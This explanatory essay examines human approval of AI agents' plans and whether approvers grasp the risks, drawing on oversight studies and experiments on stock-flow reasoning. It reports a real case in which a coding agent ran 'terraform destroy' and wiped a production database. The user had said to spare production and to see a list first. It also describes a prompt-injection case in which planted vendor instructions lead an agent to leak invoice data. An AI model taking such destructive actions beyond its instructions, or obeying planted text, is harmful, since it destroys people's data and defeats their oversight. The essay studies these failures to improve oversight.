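# Human approval of AI-proposed plans before execution, and whether approvers understand the risks

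## Approving a plan before it is carried out

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it take actions such as editing files, sending messages, running commands or using websites. Many agents first write a plan, which is a sequence of steps toward a goal, and wait for a person, the reviewer, to agree to it. Approval is the reviewer's decision to let a plan or an action go ahead. Execution is the stage when the agent carries it out, with real effects such as deleting a file or making a payment. Before execution, the reviewer has only a description to judge by.

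Plans need approval because people give agents a goal and let them decide how to reach it. Someone who asks an agent to move a website to a new host, for example, may not specify the steps. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes this as handing over discretion along with action, since the agent now chooses the procedure. It calls the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent ends up doing the "goal-plan-execution gap". The agent may misread the goal when it writes the plan, or it may carry out a sound plan incorrectly. A reviewer who approves the plan does so between these two stages, and can check how the agent interpreted the goal before execution begins.

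Companies present approval as what keeps the user in charge. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because the system would ask permission before consequential actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) give a better argument for approval in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project folder depends on how the owner uses that folder. The owner's request to the agent rarely includes this information, and only the owner can supply it. On this view, approval lets the user provide missing information as well as veto the plan.

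The argument shows that users know best what they want, but not that they know what a given command will do. They need both kinds of knowledge to approve a plan. Passi and Singh give the example of a pause button, which does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

### Reaching the goal, and what else happens

A reviewer can check whether a plan's steps will achieve its goal and what else those steps will do, and a plan can pass one check while failing the other badly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing instructions planted by an attacker, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks to send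 that file to the auditor. The request looks like a proper way to deliver the report, since the user has allowed both the tool and the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but it would disclose the rows the user wanted to withhold.

Part of the difficulty is that reviewers can check a plan's steps against the goal but have no list of unwanted effects to check them against. The invoice case is easy in this respect because the user stated the restriction at the start. Most people who ask for a tidier folder do not add that the tax records should be kept.

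### Whole plans and single actions

A user can approve an agent's whole plan before work starts, or approve each action just before the agent takes it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a particular command. For example, a user who approves the step "remove the temporary files" cannot tell whether the command that later carries it out will name the right folder.

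The exact command often does not exist yet when the reviewer reads the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model acting as a daily assistant first writes a plan in ordinary text. During execution, the assistant turns each step into an exact instruction to a piece of software, such as one that creates an alarm, and the user can approve that instruction, comment on it or specify another. The user reviews the plan and the instruction separately, and can only catch an error in the alarm's time when reviewing the instruction.

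Single-action approval has the opposite weakness, because a reviewer could approve each action on reasonable grounds and still allow a sequence they would have refused as a whole. Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, which are visible in the proposed action itself, from cumulative ones, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier events. A transfer to a forbidden recipient is a local violation, while the invoice file is a cumulative one because the problem is where its contents came from.

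Wang and colleagues note that a request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file change and command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats approval of every action as impossible once the chains of actions grow long. It recommends human decisions at defined points instead, placed according to how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. A plan is a natural place for one of these decisions, though that single decision then has to cover many actions.

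### Where people approve plans

Programmers encounter this practice most often. In the plan mode of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a plan. In most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan, which the user can first rewrite in a text editor. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can then choose to check each edit by hand or let the agent continue in "auto mode", where a second model reviews its actions in the user's place. In auto mode, approving the plan may be the last human check before the work is finished.

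xAI's coding agent has a similar mode. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends it for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. Some developers plan with an agent without using a special mode. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that one way developers supervise agents is "co-planning", in which they draft a plan with the agent beforehand because an agent left to itself often fills gaps in the instructions wrongly.

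Agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard raise the same issue in a less predictable setting. Magentic-UI, a research system of this kind, shows the user an editable plan before it takes any action. *Magentic-UI* (2025) suggests that users could then watch the execution less closely. That seems right only if the plan already contains what they would have been watching for, which is doubtful on a live screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) notes that a single click can confirm a destructive operation, that relevant facts about the system may be hidden or out of date, and that some permission prompts appear only after the agent has formed its plan.

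Plan approval is also used for physical machinery. *Osprey* (2025) presents a software framework for particle accelerator control systems that generates a complete plan before it calls any tool. Operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything changes in the machine.

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for human approval while the agent runs. All 21 rely on people in some form, whether through approvals, written rules or limits on what the agent can reach. The count of 15 covers approval of individual operations, so it does not show how many of the systems also stop for approval of a whole plan.

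### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code run a command it had proposed, and the command deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online community he founded that now runs free courses in data and machine-learning engineering. This was the live database that users depended on, and it held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. Grigorev published the story in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* is a later interview in which he gives more detail.

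The command is part of Terraform, a tool for managing rented computing equipment. The user writes a description of the servers and databases that should exist, and Terraform makes the provider's account match it, so the user doesn't have to create them by hand on the provider's website. *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, by Terraform's maker HashiCorp, describes the basic commands. `terraform plan` lists the needed changes without making them, and `terraform apply` carries them out. `terraform destroy` removes everything that Terraform manages using the files in the current folder.

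Terraform uses a state file to record which item in the description corresponds to which real machine or database. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that this file is stored by default in the folder where the user runs the tool. If the file is missing, Terraform proposes to build everything again, even though the system may have been running for years. The `terraform destroy` command removes the real objects listed in the state file. Because the command does not name that file, the same command can delete some test equipment or all the systems a business runs on, depending on which state file is in use.

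Grigorev wanted to move another of his websites to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which already hosted the course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he put the site in the platform's Terraform project to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. He was working on a new laptop, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one.

He let the agent run `plan` and then `apply`. He was confused to see a long list of items to create, since most of the infrastructure already existed. In the interview he says there were a hundred, when he had expected five or six. He had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the changes were already under way as he took in the number. He stopped the agent, asked for the reason and learned that Terraform had no record of the existing system. At this stage he caught the problem, though a little late, because he knew roughly how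 many items to expect.

He told the agent to use the AWS command-line tool to find and delete only the duplicates that now existed. He recalls in the interview that he also told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder, including its state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the new items with the old ones. He thought the cleanup had finished by then. The agent unpacked the archive, and he did not notice that this replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform.

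The agent then wrote that it could not complete the deletion with the method it had been using and would run `terraform destroy`. The reason it gave was that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform "would be cleaner and simpler". This looked logical to Grigorev, and he did not stop the agent.

He approved the plan by not objecting, without typing "yes". His own timeline lists the destructive step as an "auto-approve" command, which suggests that Terraform did not wait for its usual confirmation either. HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* shows that this confirmation gives the number of resources to be destroyed and warns that "There is no undo." His silence is weaker evidence that he considered the decision than a typed answer would be, but he remembers the agent's reason and remembers finding it convincing.

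It was a decent reason. According to HashiCorp, `terraform destroy` leaves alone whatever the current project does not manage. If the state file had been the one Grigorev believed was in place, the command would have removed only the leftover duplicates. But the old file was in place, so the command removed the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform. It is unclear whether it also removed the duplicates, because a state file older than the duplicates should not have listed them, and his post can be read either way. If they did survive, the same unseen file explains both the damage and the command's failure to remove them.

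He discovered the loss when the course website would not load. He told Rootly that he was calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at two. But deleting the database had also deleted the automatic backups, which he had not known would happen. The command had looked harmless because he did not know the file had been swapped, and because he did not know the backups would be deleted too, he had not realized how much damage a mistake would do.

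Around midnight he paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about ten per cent to his bill. The support staff found a copy of the database that he could not see from his account. They restored it almost exactly 24 hours after the deletion, and he rebuilt the database from it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He had not arranged for that copy to exist, and while he waited he had to consider that the older courses' records might be lost permanently.

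Press accounts of the evening differ from the developer's. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026) reports that the agent ran the command to prepare for setting things up correctly from the state file, and Financial Express' *Prompt like a 6-year-old* suggests that his own instructions led to it. By his account, the agent proposed the command to finish a cleanup and gave a reason, which he accepted. He was recalling the events after he knew the outcome, but he was the one watching the screen, and he calls the incident his own fault.

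He could first have run `terraform plan -destroy`, which lists what a destroy would remove without removing it (HashiCorp, *terraform destroy command*). Seeing the course database on that list would presumably have stopped him, as the list of a hundred items had earlier. He has since barred agents from running Terraform commands, and he now reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

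Grigorev teaches Terraform, so the case is hard to attribute to carelessness or inexperience. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run `terraform destroy`, "because I know exactly what that does". He knew the tool and what he wanted from it, and he had followed the agent's argument for how one would achieve the other. This leaves open what he had understood when he gave his approval.

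## What it means to understand a plan's risks

Grigorev could have repeated the agent's proposal and the reason for it, but he could not have predicted which machines would disappear. Whether he understood the plan depends on which of these abilities "understood" refers to.

### Five abilities

Suppose an office's shared drive is nearly full, and the manager asks an agent to free half of it. The agent proposes to list the files nobody has opened for two years, copy them to cheap online storage, compare the copies with the originals, delete the originals, and email the staff the files' new location.

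Restating the steps is the easiest ability, because the manager needs only the plan's text. Checking that the steps reach the goal is a little harder, because she has to find out how much space the old files take up. If they fill only a tenth of the drive, the agent could carry out every step correctly and still not free half of it.

To predict side effects, she needs to know things about the office that the plan leaves out. Current spreadsheets may pull figures from the old files, and those links will break when the files are removed. Perhaps only two people can open the personnel folder on the shared drive, but everyone can open it in the online store. She won't find either problem by rereading the steps, because they contain no mistakes.

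Predicting what changes if one assumption fails is a separate ability. The plan assumes that the computer records a new date whenever someone opens a file, but some systems do not. On such a system, the agent would archive a price list that staff consult every morning but last edited three years ago, because it would look abandoned. The manager has this ability if she can say which files would go missing once someone tells her that the system does not record these dates, even if she had not suspected the problem herself.

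To find a planted error, an approver has to suspect a problem without being prompted. For example, a colleague might swap two steps before she sees the plan, so that the agent deletes the originals before comparing the copies with them. The plan still contains every step, and a quick summary of it would sound the same. To notice the swap, she has to know that the comparison is meant to catch a bad copy while the agent can still make another.

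Someone who has worked in the office for years might foresee the broken spreadsheets but miss the swapped steps, while a careful outsider might do the opposite. Both could restate the plan perfectly, so understanding a plan's risks has to mean more than being able to restate the plan and see how it reaches the goal.

### Self-reported and tested understanding

The manager's employer could ask her to rate how well she understands the plan (self-reported understanding) or ask her questions that have right and wrong answers, such as what will happen to the price list (tested understanding). A self-rating is quick to collect and works for any plan, but it measures how sure she feels. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical analysis, argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding.

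The best-known evidence for this comes from twelve studies that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account of how the item worked. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

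They found little or no such drop for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise describe adults as much more accurate about these kinds of knowledge. A plan has the form of a procedure, so a reader can probably judge quite well whether she could follow the steps, but she may mistake being able to follow them for knowing what they will do to the drive. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a similar confusion between knowing how to operate a device and knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Nobody in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments reviewed a plan, so applying their findings to plans is an inference.

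Part of the drop may be due to regression to the mean, a statistical effect that Wilson discusses in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. People who overrate themselves by chance the first time will tend to give a lower rating the second time, even if they have learned nothing. This effect does not easily explain the steadier ratings of procedures, unless those ratings started out less extreme.

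Trying to explain some things also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of things they haven't tried to explain. Wilson had participants rate their understanding of twelve devices and explain six of them, and ratings fell even further for the six they didn't explain. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing lowered people's ratings even for unrelated things. Trying to explain something therefore seems to make people more modest in general, as well as showing them particular gaps. A reviewer who lowers her rating after trying to explain a plan has become more cautious, but measuring how much she knows requires asking her questions that have right answers.

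Public policies resemble plans more than zippers do, because people judge them before seeing their effects. Philip Fernbach and colleagues report, in an abstract Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, that asking people to explain in detail how a policy works weakened their illusion of understanding it and made their attitudes more moderate. Asking them to list their reasons for preferring the policy did neither. A reviewer who can give a reason for approving a plan, as Grigorev could, may therefore be no closer to noticing what she does not know about it.

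The agent's apparent competence could add to the problem. Wilson cites an experiment in which people claimed to understand made-up phenomena better when they heard that scientists understood them and that the explanation was easily available. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to AI answers will strengthen such illusions of understanding, particularly when people wrongly believe the source has explained something deeply. A fluent plan might have this effect on a reviewer, though neither source tests that.

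### Tests of a decision-maker's grasp

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a set of tests for people who decide whether to deploy an advanced AI system, a much larger decision than approving a drive cleanup. These people use a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. A good safety case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that now that AI can write safety cases, a coherent one may exist without anyone understanding it.

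Under one proposal, the decision-maker would state in writing that she understands the plan well enough to make the decision, and would support this by showing that she can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. The proposal includes tests of these abilities for RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write its product code.

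In one test of explanation, the decision-maker describes the main argument without help to someone unfamiliar with it, and passes if the listener can then restate it. In a test of prediction, an expert prepares six changes, such as halving the capacity of the people overseeing the agent or updating the model without checking it again, and keeps them hidden until the test. The decision-maker writes down how each change would shift the dangers and which claims it would weaken. She needs at least five correct or well-reasoned answers to pass, and any confident mistake is recorded. In another test, an expert plants two or three substantial errors in a plausible analysis without telling her how many, and she has to find and explain them all. Well-argued false alarms do not count against her.

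She also lists what she does not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. This is a sensible standard, because nobody understands everything about a system. The office manager needs to know about the file dates, because the choice of files depends on them, but she does not need to know how the copying software works as long as it copies correctly.

Barrett and colleagues report that they devised the tests but did not take them, and nobody else has tried them yet, so it is unknown whether people who pass make better decisions, or whether five out of six is the right pass mark. The decision-maker also evaluates some of her own answers about the decision itself, and those evaluations have the same weakness as other self-reports. Writing the statements reportedly helped by forcing team members to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on themselves.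 One of them remarked that a good argument may leave a reader sure that she has understood it before she has.

The tests would take hours, which may be acceptable for a deployment decision but not for each of the dozens of approvals a programmer gives in a day. Shorter tests can use the same ideas. Swapping two steps in the archive plan takes a minute, and so does asking the manager what would happen if the dates were wrong.

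### Expecting the agent to choose as one would

No plan settles every choice in advance. The step "Compare the copies with the originals" leaves open what the agent should do if one copy is bad. A manager who would stop and ask somebody may assume that the agent will do the same, and so think she has approved a plan that includes asking.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested a simple version of this assumption. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine choices about money, involving gambles, delayed payments, gifts to strangers and games with other participants. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot instructed to decide for a busy user. They saw the chatbot's instructions, which contained nothing about the user's tastes, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the average answer from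 OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In two tasks, people's average predictions of what an AI would do were close to what they chose for themselves. When they could give away any part of 100 tokens, people gave 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it was more generous and gave 49. In a gamble with a 35 per cent chance of tripling the stake, people staked 32 tokens out of 100 on average and predicted 36, while GPT-4o was more cautious and staked 12.

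He and colleagues summarise this with a measure of relative accuracy. If P is the average prediction, Y the AI's average choice and X the average human choice, the measure is

1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|).

The measure equals 1 when people predict the AI's choice exactly and 0 when their prediction matches the average human choice. Across the nine problems, it ranged from 0.08 to about 0.20, with the highest value for the gift of 100 tokens.

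Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI. For each extra token they gave away in the 100-token problem, they predicted that the AI would give about a third of a token more. Across the nine problems, the corresponding figure ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The pattern held for a gift problem participants had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating earlier answers. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices more accurately or projected substantially less.

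In September 2025, 300 other people predicted what human participants would choose. They projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Presumably projection does less harm when the other party is human, because people's average choices are close to what people expect of each other.

He and colleagues also give a model of why this matters for delegation. Let b be the difference between the AI's choice and the average person's ideal choice, and θ the difference between this user's ideal choice and the average one. If b averages out to zero over many problems, the user's expected loss from delegating is E[b²] + θ², where E[b²] is the average of b squared. But the user believes that it is

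r²E[b²] + (1 − ρ)²θ².

Here r is how far she recognises the AI's departures from human choices, and ρ is how far she projects her own tastes onto the AI. The accuracy measure estimates r. With r at 0.15 and ρ at 0.4, both within the experiment's ranges, she would count about 2 per cent of the loss from the AI's departures and 36 per cent of the loss from her own unusual tastes. She would then delegate decisions that she should investigate herself. In the model, a better-aligned AI can also leave such a user worse off, because she may start delegating to it before it is good enough.

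The experiment used single choices about small sums, and GPT-4o is now an old model. He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect, though they think people will keep projecting their own tastes. A written plan also reduces some of the guesswork by stating many of the agent's choices, so the finding applies mainly to choices the plan doesn't state.

### From approval to understanding

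The claim that approval keeps the user in charge seems to rest on an argument like this:

1. The reviewer read the plan.
2. Anyone who reads the plan can foresee its main risks.
3. A reviewer who foresaw an unacceptable risk would refuse.
4. Therefore, a reviewer who approves has seen the main risks and accepted them.

The conclusion does not follow, because a person who can foresee a risk may still fail to think of it. If reviewers always refuse when they foresee an unacceptable risk, an approval shows only that the reviewer foresaw no unacceptable risk, which is also true of a reviewer who foresaw no risks. The argument becomes valid if we assume that anyone who reads the plan *does* foresee its main risks, but this is much harder to believe.

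The assumption that the reviewer read the plan is the easiest to defend. People can approve without reading, and Grigorev approved merely by letting the agent continue. But designers can disable the approval button until the reviewer has gone through the plan, and people whose own files are at stake have good reason to read carefully. This defense seems largely right, but it covers only whether the reviewer read the plan. A manager who has read the archive plan twice may still be able only to restate it.

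The assumption about foresight is the weakest. The side effects depend on facts about the office that are missing from the plan, and slow or delayed effects are even harder to foresee. If the argument covers only the main risks, which an experienced reviewer will know, then the evidence of understanding comes from the reviewer's experience, and the approval adds little to it. Anyone who has managed a shared drive, for example, might well think of broken links. Experience also did not protect Grigorev from a file swap he had not noticed.

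The plan could also list its own risks. This would help with risks the agent has identified, but an agent that wrongly trusts the file dates will not list them as a risk.

The premise that people always refuse a plan when they foresee an unacceptable risk is also doubtful. An employee may approve a plan she thinks too dangerous because her boss wants it done by Friday, or because she expects someone else to catch the problem. Defining whatever a person knowingly approves as acceptable to her would make the premise trivial, since an employee who approved under threat of dismissal would then count as having accepted the risk. The premise is better limited to people who can refuse freely and would bear the loss themselves, because it is usually true of them. But many reviewers approve plans whose losses would fall on customers or colleagues.

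Even the weaker claim that approval is some evidence of understanding holds only if people who understand a plan approve it more often than people who do not. If the archive plan is sound, a manager who understands it will approve it, but so will one who has only skimmed it, so her approval is little evidence that she understands it. If the plan would destroy files that the office needs, a manager who understands it will normally refuse, so approval is evidence that she did not understand it.

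### Four hard cases

The word "normally" matters because a reviewer can approve a harmful plan while fully understanding the risk. The manager may know that the spreadsheets will break and approve anyway, because the drive will be full tomorrow and an assistant can repair the links next week. But if a broken link then causes a wrong invoice, the agent's log will show the same click as for a careless approval. A note made at the time of approval, listing the links she expected to break, would show that she had understood the risk.

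An approver may also approve a sound plan for the wrong reason. Suppose an agent proposes to copy files and then delete the originals, and she approves because she believes deleted files stay in a recycle bin for a month, which is false on this drive. The copies are good, so nothing goes wrong and nobody corrects her. Later, the same belief will lead her to approve a plan that deletes files without copying them. Asking her what would happen if a copy failed would have revealed the mistake.

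Refusals are no easier to interpret. A colleague who refuses every plan containing the word "delete" would refuse the archive plan with the steps in either order. If he receives the version with the steps swapped, he prevents a possible loss and seems to have noticed the error. Crediting him with understanding it would require knowing that he would have approved the correct version.

The manager may also approve because this agent's plans have worked before, without claiming to foresee the risks herself. That is not necessarily a fault. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), Keil describes laypeople's understanding as coarse and full of gaps, and argues that science succeeds partly because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. His *Folkscience* (2003) describes an ability to judge and rely on other people's expertise. Barrett and colleagues allow for what they call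 warranted deference, in which the decision-maker relies on someone else's grasp of a part she cannot reconstruct, provided that she knows what role the part plays and can defend her trust.

For an agent, that defence has to rest on earlier plans whose results somebody checked after execution. A list of earlier approvals is not enough, and neither is the manager's familiarity with the agent, since experience seemed to help little in the study by He and colleagues. The earlier jobs should also resemble this one. Forty successful archives of old photographs are weak evidence that an agent can safely archive a drive full of linked spreadsheets, and one model's record may not apply to its replacement.

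How much damage a failure would do matters too. An agent that fails on 7 per cent of its jobs still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing forty in a row. Forty successes on similar drives are a reasonable basis for approval if the office can restore the files from a separate backup in an hour, but not if the agent is about to delete the only copy of the accounts. In that case, the manager should find out what the deletion would remove or ask someone who knows.

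## Why a plan's consequences are hard to foresee on paper

The office manager can check what a deletion would remove by asking for a list of the files. An effect that builds up over several years is harder to check because there is nothing to list yet. She has to work it out from the plan, and in experiments, educated people have often reasoned badly about gradual change even in very simple problems.

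Most of these experiments concern stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bath, and its flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. A stock rises while its inflow is larger than its outflow and falls while its inflow is smaller. If someone turns the tap down but it still runs faster than the drain, the water keeps rising, only more slowly.

Feedback and delay make a stock harder to predict. Feedback occurs when the size of a stock affects what flows into or out of it, as when a savings account earns interest on its balance. A delay is the time between an action and its effect, such as the minute a shower takes to warm up after someone turns the handle. A person who does not allow for it keeps turning the handle and gets scalded.

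### A smaller catch

Suppose a fishery holds 1,000 tonnes of fish. Growth and breeding add 10 per cent a year, currently 100 tonnes, but the boats take 160 tonnes, so the stock is shrinking by 60 tonnes a year. An agent asked to protect the fishery proposes to retire the oldest boats, which would cut the annual catch to 135 tonnes, and then to close the spawning grounds in spring, which would cut it to 120. It proposes to survey the fish again after five years.

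Each step of the plan slows the stock's decline, but the two together don't stop it. Retiring the boats reduces the yearly loss from 60 tonnes to 35, and closing the spawning grounds reduces it to 20. Together they cut the catch by a quarter and the loss by two-thirds, and until the fish run out, there will be more of them than without the plan. A member of the fishery's council could check all of this, find it correct, and approve the plan in the belief that the stock will recover. But the stock will keep shrinking, because the fishery will still catch 120 tonnes a year and only 100 tonnes will be replaced.

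The stock shrinks by 20 tonnes in the first year and by more each year after that, because the fish add 10 per cent of whatever remains, and a smaller stock adds less. A more careful member might notice the first year's loss, divide 1,000 tonnes by 20, and conclude that the council has 50 years to find a better plan. That would be right if the fish added 100 tonnes every year.

The exact result takes only a little algebra. At 1,200 tonnes, growth of 10 per cent would replace a catch of 120 exactly, and the stock would hold steady. The fishery starts 200 tonnes short of that level. If it is d tonnes short in one year, it holds 1,200 − d tonnes, and a year later it holds

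1.1 × (1200 − d) − 120 = 1200 − 1.1d.

The shortfall therefore grows by 10 per cent a year, and after t years the stock is

1200 − 200 × 1.1^t.

This reaches zero when 1.1^t equals 6, after about 18.8 years, so the plan delays the loss of the fish from the eleventh year to the nineteenth. Eight more years of fishing may be worth having, but neither council member expected that result.

| Year | No plan | Plan, if growth stayed at 100 tonnes | Plan, with growth at 10% of the stock |
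|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 634 | 900 | 878 |
| 10 | 44 | 800 | 681 |
| 15 | 0 | 700 | 365 |
| 18 | 0 | 640 | 88 |
| 19 | 0 | 620 | 0 |

The survey in year five would probably not reveal the mistake, because it should find 878 tonnes where the careful member expected 900, and a gap of 22 tonnes could easily fall within the error of counting fish at sea. By year ten the gap is plain, but the catch would have to be cut further to hold the stock steady. A limit of 100 tonnes would have been enough at the start, but the fish can now replace only 68. If the council adopted the 100-tonne limit then, the fish would run out about twelve years later.

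Fish often grow and breed faster when fewer of them compete for food, so a real stock might settle at a lower level instead of vanishing. The plan does not mention the biology that determines which would happen. A council member needs only the first of the five abilities described earlier to restate the three steps, but seeing the danger requires predicting what changes if the assumption of steady growth fails.

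### Bathtubs, shops and the atmosphere

For *Bathtub dynamics*, Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed MIT graduate students a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch how the amount of water in the tub would change. *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) reports that fewer than half drew it correctly. But Sterman’s *Does formal system dynamics training improve people’s understanding of accumulation?* gives a score of 83 per cent for the simplest bathtub task, so the lower figure presumably comes from a harder pattern of flows.

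Cronin and colleagues used a similar problem about a department store. A graph shows how many people enter and leave during each of 30 minutes, and participants say when the most people entered, when the most left, when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest. They can answer without adding anything up. The store is fullest in minute 13, where the two lines cross, because until then more people enter than leave. After that more people leave than enter, and these losses are clearly larger than the earlier gains, so the store is emptiest at the end.

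The first group was 173 graduate students, mainly from MIT's business school, who had all studied calculus. Almost all of them could read the graph, with 96 per cent finding the busiest minute for arrivals and 95 per cent the busiest for departures. Only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. The most common mistake, which 29 per cent made, was to choose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. The store was filling fastest then, but it kept filling for another five minutes.

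Cronin and colleagues call this reasoning the correlation heuristic. People who use it assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows, peaking when its inflow peaks and falling when its inflow falls. A council member who reasoned this way would expect a plan to produce more fish just because it reduces the catch.

Another 282 students at the same business school each saw one of eight graphs of people entering and leaving, and were asked to draw the number inside. When the flows were steady, 17 per cent drew the wrong line, compared with 81 per cent for the hardest pattern, in which arrivals rose along an S-shaped curve. Overall, 46 per cent were wrong, and 71 per cent of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or of the net flow (inflow minus outflow).

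One of the eight patterns resembles the fishery plan as the council sees it. Arrivals rise steadily toward the number of departures but stay below it until the final minute, so the store keeps losing people, but more and more slowly. The correct drawing is a line that falls and then levels off. About 42 per cent of the students who saw this pattern got it wrong, and 69 per cent of the wrong drawings had the same rising shape as the inflow or the net flow, apparently because the students mistook a shrinking loss of people for a gain.

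Carelessness does not seem to explain such results. In another study, the experimenter told 32 undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as they had answered all four questions correctly, and would otherwise have to stay for an hour. Only five found the fullest minute on the first try, about the same proportion as in a group without that incentive. The experimenter told students which answers were wrong but not why, and they tried again. By the sixth attempt 81 per cent had the answer, and the rest never found it. Even that figure may overstate their understanding, because someone who keeps guessing among 30 minutes will soon rule out the likely ones.

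Another 37 undergraduates first did a warm-up exercise in which ten people enter an empty store every minute and five leave. The students had to write down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. Nearly half got this wrong, mostly by writing 5 every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. None of the students who got it wrong could then say when the store in the next problem was fullest, while about half of the others could.

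Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested the same reasoning on a question of public policy. They gave 212 MIT graduate students a plain description of how carbon dioxide builds up in the air, taken from an international climate science panel's summary for policymakers. They then showed the students a graph of the concentration rising to 400 parts per million and leveling off by 2100. The students had to draw how much carbon dioxide oceans and plants would remove each year, and then the emissions that would produce the concentrations in the graph. The instructions stated that emissions at the time were about twice the removal.

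For the concentration to level off, emissions must fall until they equal removal. But 84 per cent of the students drew lines that broke the rules of accumulation, and nearly two-thirds showed emissions staying above removal while the concentration held steady. Typically, they drew emissions rising a little and then levelling off, just as the concentration did. Disagreement about climate science cannot easily explain these errors, because the students drew the removal line themselves and then drew emissions that were inconsistent with it.

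The students' mistake makes weak policies look sufficient. Someone who believes that steady emissions produce a steady concentration will approve a plan that only stops emissions from growing. The concentration would keep rising even if every promise in the plan were kept.

### Whether the graphs cause the errors

Researchers disagree about how much of this difficulty comes from how the problems look on the page. Peaks stand out on a line graph, so a person in a hurry may choose one. If that were the whole explanation, the findings would have little to do with plans, which people mostly read as text.

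Cronin and colleagues tested this by shortening the store problem to twelve minutes and presenting the same figures in four ways to another class at MIT. These were the shares of correct answers on the two harder questions:

| Format | When the store was fullest | When it was emptiest |
|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph | 69% | 55% |
| Table of numbers | 54% | 45% |
| Sentences | 47% | 42% |

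They conclude that the format does not explain the errors, since people did no better with tables or sentences than with graphs. Changing the story did not help either. Scores did not differ significantly between versions when 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University received the problem as one about a store, a bathtub or the distance between two cars.

These results rule out less than the conclusion suggests. People shown the bar graph did 17 percentage points better on the first question than those shown the line graph. With about 64 people in each group, that gap could be a real effect or luck (the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance was 7 per cent). The groups in the experiment with different stories had between 13 and 18 members, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

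The format also affected which mistake people made. Among people who gave a wrong answer about the fullest minute, 44 per cent of those shown the line graph named the minute of fastest filling, compared with 16 per cent of those shown the bar graph and 6 per cent or less of those shown the table or the sentences. So part of the correlation heuristic seems to be a response to a conspicuous peak. Without one, many people who did not know the answer made some other error or said that nobody could work it out.

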